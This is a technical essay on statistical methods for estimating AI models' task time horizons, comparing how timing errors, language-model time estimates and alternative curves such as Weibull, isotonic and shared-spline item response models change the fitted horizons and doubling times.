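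A fixed delay lengthens short tasks by a larger factor than long ones, so it causes a larger error for short tasks on the logarithmic scale. If the evaluator in the running example added 20 seconds to every time, the half-minute questions would move to 50 seconds, while the 16-minute ones would barely move. This would compress the short end of the scale and make the curve steeper, whereas random errors make it shallower. The slope would rise to 0.94, the 50 percent horizon to 3.3 minutes and the 80 percent horizon to 72 seconds.

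A fixed delay also makes doubling times look longer. If one model has a true horizon of 5 seconds and a later one has a true horizon of 3 minutes, they are 5.2 doublings apart. Adding 20 seconds to every human time makes the horizons appear to be about 25 seconds and 3 minutes 20 seconds, which are only three doublings apart, so the doubling time looks 1.7 times as long as it is. This error can affect answer-only trends that go back to GPT-2 because the early models' horizons depend on questions that take people only seconds.

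Evaluators also have to decide whether the human times include reading. Either choice is defensible if they apply it to every question. They can't put a benchmark of long texts on the same scale as a benchmark of puzzles if only the first was timed with reading included.

### Times estimated by a language model

Timing people on thousands of questions is expensive, so answer-only studies take many of their human times from a language model. These estimates depend somewhat on the wording of the request. *AgentTime* (2026) found that asking how long it takes to "finish" a task instead of "complete" it shifted the estimates of two recent models by 7 and 11 percent. These shifts are small compared with the errors in METR's human estimates.

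Differences between models can be much larger. The developer of one machine-learning benchmark asked four language models how long a typical researcher would need to reach various scores on 17 tasks, and their answers sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The developer had independently guessed the times for three of the tasks. These guesses were about a third as long as the models' estimates for the lowest score and an eighth as long for the highest. Rescaling all the estimates to match the guesses lengthened the doubling time from 4.8 to 5.7 months, because the correction was larger for harder tasks. The guesses aren't measurements either, so it is unclear which doubling time is more accurate.

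A language model may also consistently overestimate or underestimate the human times for one kind of question. Suppose that the twenty 8-minute questions in the running example are all KenKen puzzles and that a language model rates each of them at two minutes. The 50 percent horizon falls from 2.8 to 2.1 minutes, but the slope hardly changes, so the error is not visible in the fitted curve. Adding more puzzles with the same error would not correct the horizon.

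Ordinary resampling misses such errors because it reuses the recorded times. Drawing different puzzles from the same benchmark gives the same wrong time. Drawing whole benchmarks does a little better, since some resamples leave out the puzzles, but an error shared by all the benchmarks with estimated times appears in nearly every resample.

Liu and colleagues infer times from which models solve which tasks, rather than asking for the times. Using these times to fit a horizon would be partly circular, since a task would count as a long task just because models often fail it.

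Ward and colleagues treated timing errors more carefully than most. They calibrated a noise model on all their questions and added random errors to the human times in every resample. This makes the intervals wider and more realistic, but it resembles SIMEX without the extrapolation back to zero error. If they drew the new errors around the recorded times, each resample contains both the original errors and the new ones, so its curve is flatter than the direct fit. This might also explain why GPT-6 Astra's mathematics horizon was 15 minutes in the direct fit but 24 in the median resample, since extra noise tends to lengthen a strong model's horizon. Independent random errors also can't represent a mistake that affects a whole benchmark.

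The more useful check was to drop the estimated times. With only the measured times, Ward and colleagues' doubling time stayed roughly the same, although its interval became much wider. This is fairly good evidence that the language model's estimates did not create the trend.

Timing a few people on every benchmark would help check the three-minute horizon itself. If a language model's errors in estimating times for individual questions are about as large as those of METR's human estimators, timing one person on each of ten questions would usually be enough to estimate the error shared across a benchmark's questions to within a factor of about 1.7.

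## Alternatives to the logistic curve

The corrections for guesses, lapses and timing errors keep the logistic curve, but an evaluator can also replace it. The table shows five curves fitted to the 120 questions of the running example.

| Curve | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | 99 percent horizon | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.8 minutes | 52 seconds | 3.5 seconds | −62.5 |
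| Cauchy | 2.8 minutes | 54 seconds | Under a billionth of a second | −62.9 |
| Weibull | 3.2 minutes | 47 seconds | 0.9 seconds | −62.7 |
| Exponential | 3.5 minutes | 68 seconds | 3.0 seconds | −63.8 |
| Isotonic | 2 to 4 minutes | 30 to 60 seconds | No estimate | −62.4 |

The curves give similar time horizons at 50 percent success, somewhat different ones at 80 percent and very different ones at 99 percent. Their log-likelihoods are too close to tell from 120 questions which curve is right.

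### One slope for all models

The smallest change is to keep the logistic curve but give every model the same slope, β. METR made this change in March 2026 while correcting its penalty on the slope, which had mistakenly pulled every slope toward zero. Pulling each slope toward the average seemed reasonable instead. Predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as this pull grew stronger, so METR adopted the limiting case, one slope for all models.

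Sharing a slope across models makes each model's horizon less sensitive to a few odd results. When the model in the running example failed two of 20 added two-second questions, its fitted slope became shallower and its 80 percent horizon fell from 52 seconds to 33. If data from other models had held the slope at its original value, the horizon would have fallen only to 49 seconds.

Once the slope is fixed, however, a model's horizon depends only on how many tasks it passes, after weighting, and not on which ones. With the running example's slope, any model that solves 60 of the 120 questions gets a horizon of 2.83 minutes. This includes a model that solves exactly half the questions at every length, which has no horizon. *How to game the METR plot* made a similar observation about METR's data. It recovered METR's exponential trend using horizons computed from each model's overall accuracy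 and a constant β of 0.7. A shared slope is therefore safe only if the evaluator has checked that each model's success falls with human time.

### Ceilings and heavy tails

A *reliability ceiling* limits the success probability that the curve can predict for easy tasks. METR multiplied the logistic curve by 0.995, citing research on human reliability that suggests people fail trivial tasks 0.5 to 1 percent of the time. This is equivalent to fixing the lapse rate at 0.5 percent. It limits the penalty for a single failure to 5.3, whereas the penalty under the plain logistic has no limit.

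A ceiling this high helps only if lapses are rare. In the running example, the two failures on two-second questions are 10 percent of those questions, so the ceiling raises the 80 percent horizon only from 33 seconds to 37, far below the original 52.

The *Cauchy curve* allows for many more failures on easy tasks:

p = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan(β(log h − log t))

The Cauchy curve approaches 100 percent very slowly. In the running example, it predicts 94 percent success on two-second questions, while the logistic curve predicts 99.5 percent, so two failures in 20 would hardly change the Cauchy fit. But the curve is symmetric, so it also predicts 6 percent success on four-hour questions, and its 99 percent horizon is absurdly short. It is useful for testing whether a result depends on a few failures on easy tasks, but it describes poorly what a model can do dependably.

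METR also tried fitting the logistic curve by minimising the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates. The penalty for a failure is then 0.81 if the curve predicted 90 percent success and 1.0 if it predicted 99.9 percent, compared with 2.3 and 6.9 under the negative log-likelihood.

### Survival curves

Ord's exponential curve assumes that a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of human time. The *Weibull curve*, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive, lets that risk change:

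p = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

This is the exponential curve when k is 1. When k is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on, so the model does better on long tasks and worse on short ones than the exponential curve predicts. For a 50 percent horizon of three minutes, the 80 percent horizon is 58 seconds if k is 1 and 27 seconds if k is 0.6. The best fit to the running example has a k of 0.79.

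In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026, after a new analysis of METR's data found that the Weibull shape parameter k was below 1 for every AI model. Most values were around 0.6, with little difference between older and newer models, and the value for people was about 0.37. The logistic curve fitted the same data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before seeing the data. The Weibull's 99 percent horizon is about a twentieth of the logistic one, so the choice of curve matters a great deal when tasks require high reliability.

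A k below 1 is weak evidence that models recover from their mistakes. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easier and harder tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk on each task stayed constant. The long tasks that a model passes would mostly be the easier ones, so the average risk per minute would seem to fall. This explanation fits answer-only benchmarks well because they mix very different kinds of questions. It is also harder to describe a model as surviving a task minute by minute when it writes only its answer, because nobody can observe the step at which it went wrong.

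In the recorded talk *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec similarly treats a task as many necessary steps. The resulting curve is Weibull-like, with extra terms for each model and each task. Ududec wanted to explain why groups of models tended to do better or worse on the same tasks than METR's logistic fit predicted. The new fit removed this pattern in the errors, but a similar pattern between groups of tasks remained. Ududec could not say whether it came from the choice of tasks or from something else missing in the fit.

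The exponential curve has had some success in mathematics. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) studied 3,840 attempts by AI models at 50 problems that combine mathematics with programming. They measured human time as the geometric mean of the five fastest recorded solutions. After grouping problems of similar length, they found that the exponential curve typically accounted for 92 percent of the variation in log success rates between groups. They call this moderate support, which is fair because grouping hides differences between problems within each group.

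### Curves without a formula

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that success never rises with human time. It starts with the observed success rates and averages neighbouring groups wherever the rate rises with human time. If a model solved 12 of 20 two-minute questions and 14 of 20 four-minute ones, the fit would give both groups 65 percent. The running example's rates already fall at every step, so its isotonic fit repeats them. They cross 50 percent between two and four minutes, but the fit does not determine where in that range.

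Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, applied isotonic regression to METR's results for 18 models. Its mean squared error on held-out data was 0.1115, compared with 0.1212 for the logistic curve, but log-likelihood improved by only 2 percent. The 50 percent horizon doubled every 130 days under isotonic regression and every 121 days under the logistic curve.

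Ordinary bootstrap intervals are unreliable for isotonic fits. An isotonic fit is a step function whose estimate at any one length depends on only a few nearby results, so its error shrinks more slowly than a logistic curve's as data accumulate. Gulyas therefore draws smaller resamples of about *n*^(2/3) observations from *n*, or 100 from 1,000.

A *monotone spline* is a smooth curve made of short polynomial curves joined end to end, with success never rising as human time increases. Unlike the logistic curve, it can fit high and low success rates separately. METR recommended such a curve in January 2026 for estimating horizons at high success rates, provided the benchmark is large enough.

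### METR's comparison

In March 2026, METR fitted all of these except the exponential, along with several variants, to its software results. The horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 percent success and 2 at 80 percent, more than for most other models. Compared with the standard logistic fit, the alternatives lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

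METR tested the methods by removing one task family at a time, refitting a model's curve and predicting its results on the missing family. The shared-slope logistic did best on both of METR's measures, squared error and log-likelihood. METR concluded that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each model outweighed the benefit. The Weibull curve, most of the logistic variants and a local regression without a fixed formula did nearly as well. METR does not list isotonic regression among the close competitors, although it did well in Gulyas's test. The tests may differ in difficulty, because a flexible curve would have had an advantage if Gulyas's held-out data included tasks from the same families as the training data.

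The choice of tasks mattered at least as much as the choice of curve. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon by 40 percent, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

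### One difficulty curve for all models

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found a better fit to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models in October 2026 by changing how human time enters the equation. Their simpler version is

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability and *f* converts human time into difficulty. If *f* is a straight line, this is the shared-slope logistic. Nguyen and Fithian make *f* a monotone spline shared by all 26 models. METR had tried a separate spline for each model, but this did not outperform the shared-slope logistic. Sharing the spline probably helps because results from every model contribute to its shape.

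The second version is the item response model that averages over tasks of differing difficulty. Each task's difficulty is *f* plus a random amount for the task's family and another for the task itself. These random amounts can be larger at some task lengths than at others.

Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four. They graded the predictions with four scores:

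- the log-likelihood
- the squared error
- a score for predictions near 50 percent
- a score for predictions near 80 percent

The last two scores evaluate the horizons directly. For the 80 percent horizon, the penalty is 0.8 points for a failure on a task shorter than the stated horizon and 0.2 points for a pass on a longer one. For the 50 percent horizon, the penalty is 0.5 points for either error. Each score was calculated with three weightings, which weighted tasks equally, weighted task families equally, or used METR's square-root compromise, for 12 results in all.

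The shared-slope logistic beat METR's standard fit on 11 of the 12 scores, so Nguyen and Fithian used it as their benchmark. Both of their versions beat it on all 12. Because the scores are all computed from the same predictions, this is weaker evidence than 12 independent wins would be. For most individual AI models, the confidence interval for the improvement included zero, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling all 26.

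Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Between 2 and 30 minutes, *f* is nearly flat, so human time hardly predicts difficulty there. Some of these models' new 50 percent horizons were outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. For the weakest models, the fits differed mainly in the tail.

Moss, using a related item response model, saw little curvature in the same relation. One reason may be that a flat stretch of four doublings is easy to miss in a widely scattered plot that runs from seconds to a day. Moss's main analysis also lacked most models from before mid-2024. Those models have horizons inside the flat stretch, so their results best show which tasks in that stretch are harder. Nguyen and Fithian's evidence is stronger because they tested the flat stretch on held-out tasks.

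### What a flat stretch does to a horizon

Suppose that difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only a tenth of a unit, and that each unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.3, as in the running example. A model with a two-minute horizon then needs 0.39 units of extra ability to reach a 30-minute horizon, which would raise its success rate on two-minute tasks from 50 to 58 percent. Outside that range, a fifteenfold increase in the horizon would take 3.9 units and raise success on tasks at the old horizon from 50 to 96 percent.

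Equal percentage increases in the horizon therefore don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes on METR's tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Small errors in measured ability also become large errors in the horizon. In the invented example, an error of a tenth of a unit would double or halve the estimated horizon.

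Gulyas's isotonic results look like what a flat stretch would produce. The last column of the table gives a summary based on the area under the whole success curve, which doesn't depend on where the curve crosses any one level.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Area-based summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 14.5 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 12.1 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 45.4 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
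| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 57.8 minutes | 21.7 minutes | 51.6 minutes |

Between the first two models, the 50 percent horizon tripled while the area-based summary rose by only 40 percent. Between the last two, the 50 percent horizon rose by about a quarter while the 80 percent horizon grew ninefold. Both jumps would occur if a nearly flat stretch of the curve rose past 50 percent and later past 80 percent. Someone tracking only one of the horizons would have misjudged when most of the progress happened.

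### Testing answer-only questions for a flat stretch

GPT-5.5's answer-only horizon of three minutes is near the lower end of the flat stretch, and the estimates for GPT-6 Astra are near or just beyond its upper end. But the flat stretch appears in METR's software tasks, and could come from the particular tasks METR had at those lengths. Answer-only questions might have a flat stretch at other lengths, or none.

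Even if they have a flat stretch in the same place, it can't explain all of Astra's gain. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, raw scores rose by an average of 19.5 percentage points across 37 benchmarks. On competition mathematics, the rise from 39 to 77 percent multiplied the odds of success by about five. In the invented example above, crossing the entire flat stretch multiplied them by only 1.4.

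Nguyen and Fithian propose a plot that would settle whether answer-only questions have a flat stretch. An evaluator could make it as follows:

1. Collect results from models of very different strength on the same questions. Ward and colleagues' 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, would be a good start.
2. Fit an item response model that estimates each question's difficulty from those results, with a correction for guessing.
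3. Plot difficulty against the logarithm of human time, with a different colour for each benchmark.
4. Draw a smooth curve through the points that never falls, and look for places where it is nearly level.

Nguyen and Fithian add a reference line for judging the curve's slope. With both axes in standard deviations, the line has a slope of 0.71, at which log human time accounts for half of the variation in difficulty. Where the curve is much shallower than the line, a longer horizon is weak evidence of greater ability.

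In their own plot, each task's estimated difficulty combines the AI models' results with the difficulty predicted by the fit for a task of that length, which pulls the points toward the curve. With only a few models, this pull could be strong enough to hide a problem. Estimating the difficulties without human times would be safer.

The colours matter because difficulty could rise steeply with human time within each benchmark even if the points look flat overall. KenKen puzzles take people little time but are hard for models, while records of sabotage take longer but are fairly easy. If the trend appears only within benchmarks, horizons would be meaningful for each benchmark but not for the whole collection.

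Errors in the human times can also flatten the cloud of points. Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's human times are sound, but that assumption is less justified in answer-only studies. An evaluator can check for this problem by repeating the plot with only the questions that people were actually timed on. If the flat stretch disappears, bad time estimates were probably the cause, though a different mix of questions could have the same effect.

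Nguyen and Fithian's other plot shows how likely successive AI models are to pass tasks of fixed lengths, such as 1, 4, 15 and 60 minutes. On METR's tasks, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes nearly coincide, so a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at every task length.

### The case for keeping the logistic curve

The logistic curve needs little data and is easy to reproduce. METR kept it partly so outsiders could understand the method, and partly because its suite had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. Speed also mattered because reproducing METR's results takes about 300,000 fits, mostly for the confidence intervals. Answer-only studies have many more questions than METR has tasks, but the questions come from only a few dozen benchmarks, so they can't support a very flexible curve either.

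More flexible methods can also fail to give a horizon. When METR added noise to the human times, its local regression for Opus 4.6 sometimes did not cross 50 percent, whereas a logistic curve with a negative slope always does.

The choice of curve hardly affects the long-run trend. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee replaced the logistic with a deliberately crude straight line and still found exponential growth. The employee attributed this to METR's task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores on those tasks having risen at a roughly steady rate.

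The logistic fit also measures ability well, even where its time estimates are poor. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their item response model to minutes, and the results were almost identical to METR's horizons for the leading models (R² = 0.996). The abilities matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. This makes sense because the abilities and METR's horizons both depend on a model's results across the whole suite, and the flat stretch covers only part of it.

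However, a good measure of ability may not give an accurate horizon in minutes. If difficulty does not change with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, the logistic fit can rank two models correctly but misestimate the task length at which each succeeds half the time. Nguyen and Fithian argue that such an estimate should be called ability instead of time horizon.

An ability scale doesn't guarantee that equal steps mean equal progress, either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability has this property, unlike temperature in degrees Celsius.

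For a new model tested on a few hundred answer-only questions, a logistic curve with a slope shared across several models is a sensible default. The evaluator should plot the raw success rates alongside the curve, then refit with a Weibull curve and a reliability ceiling to see how much the estimated horizon changes. A shared spline is worth fitting once a dozen or more models have answered the same questions and several of them have horizons in the range where the curve might be flat.
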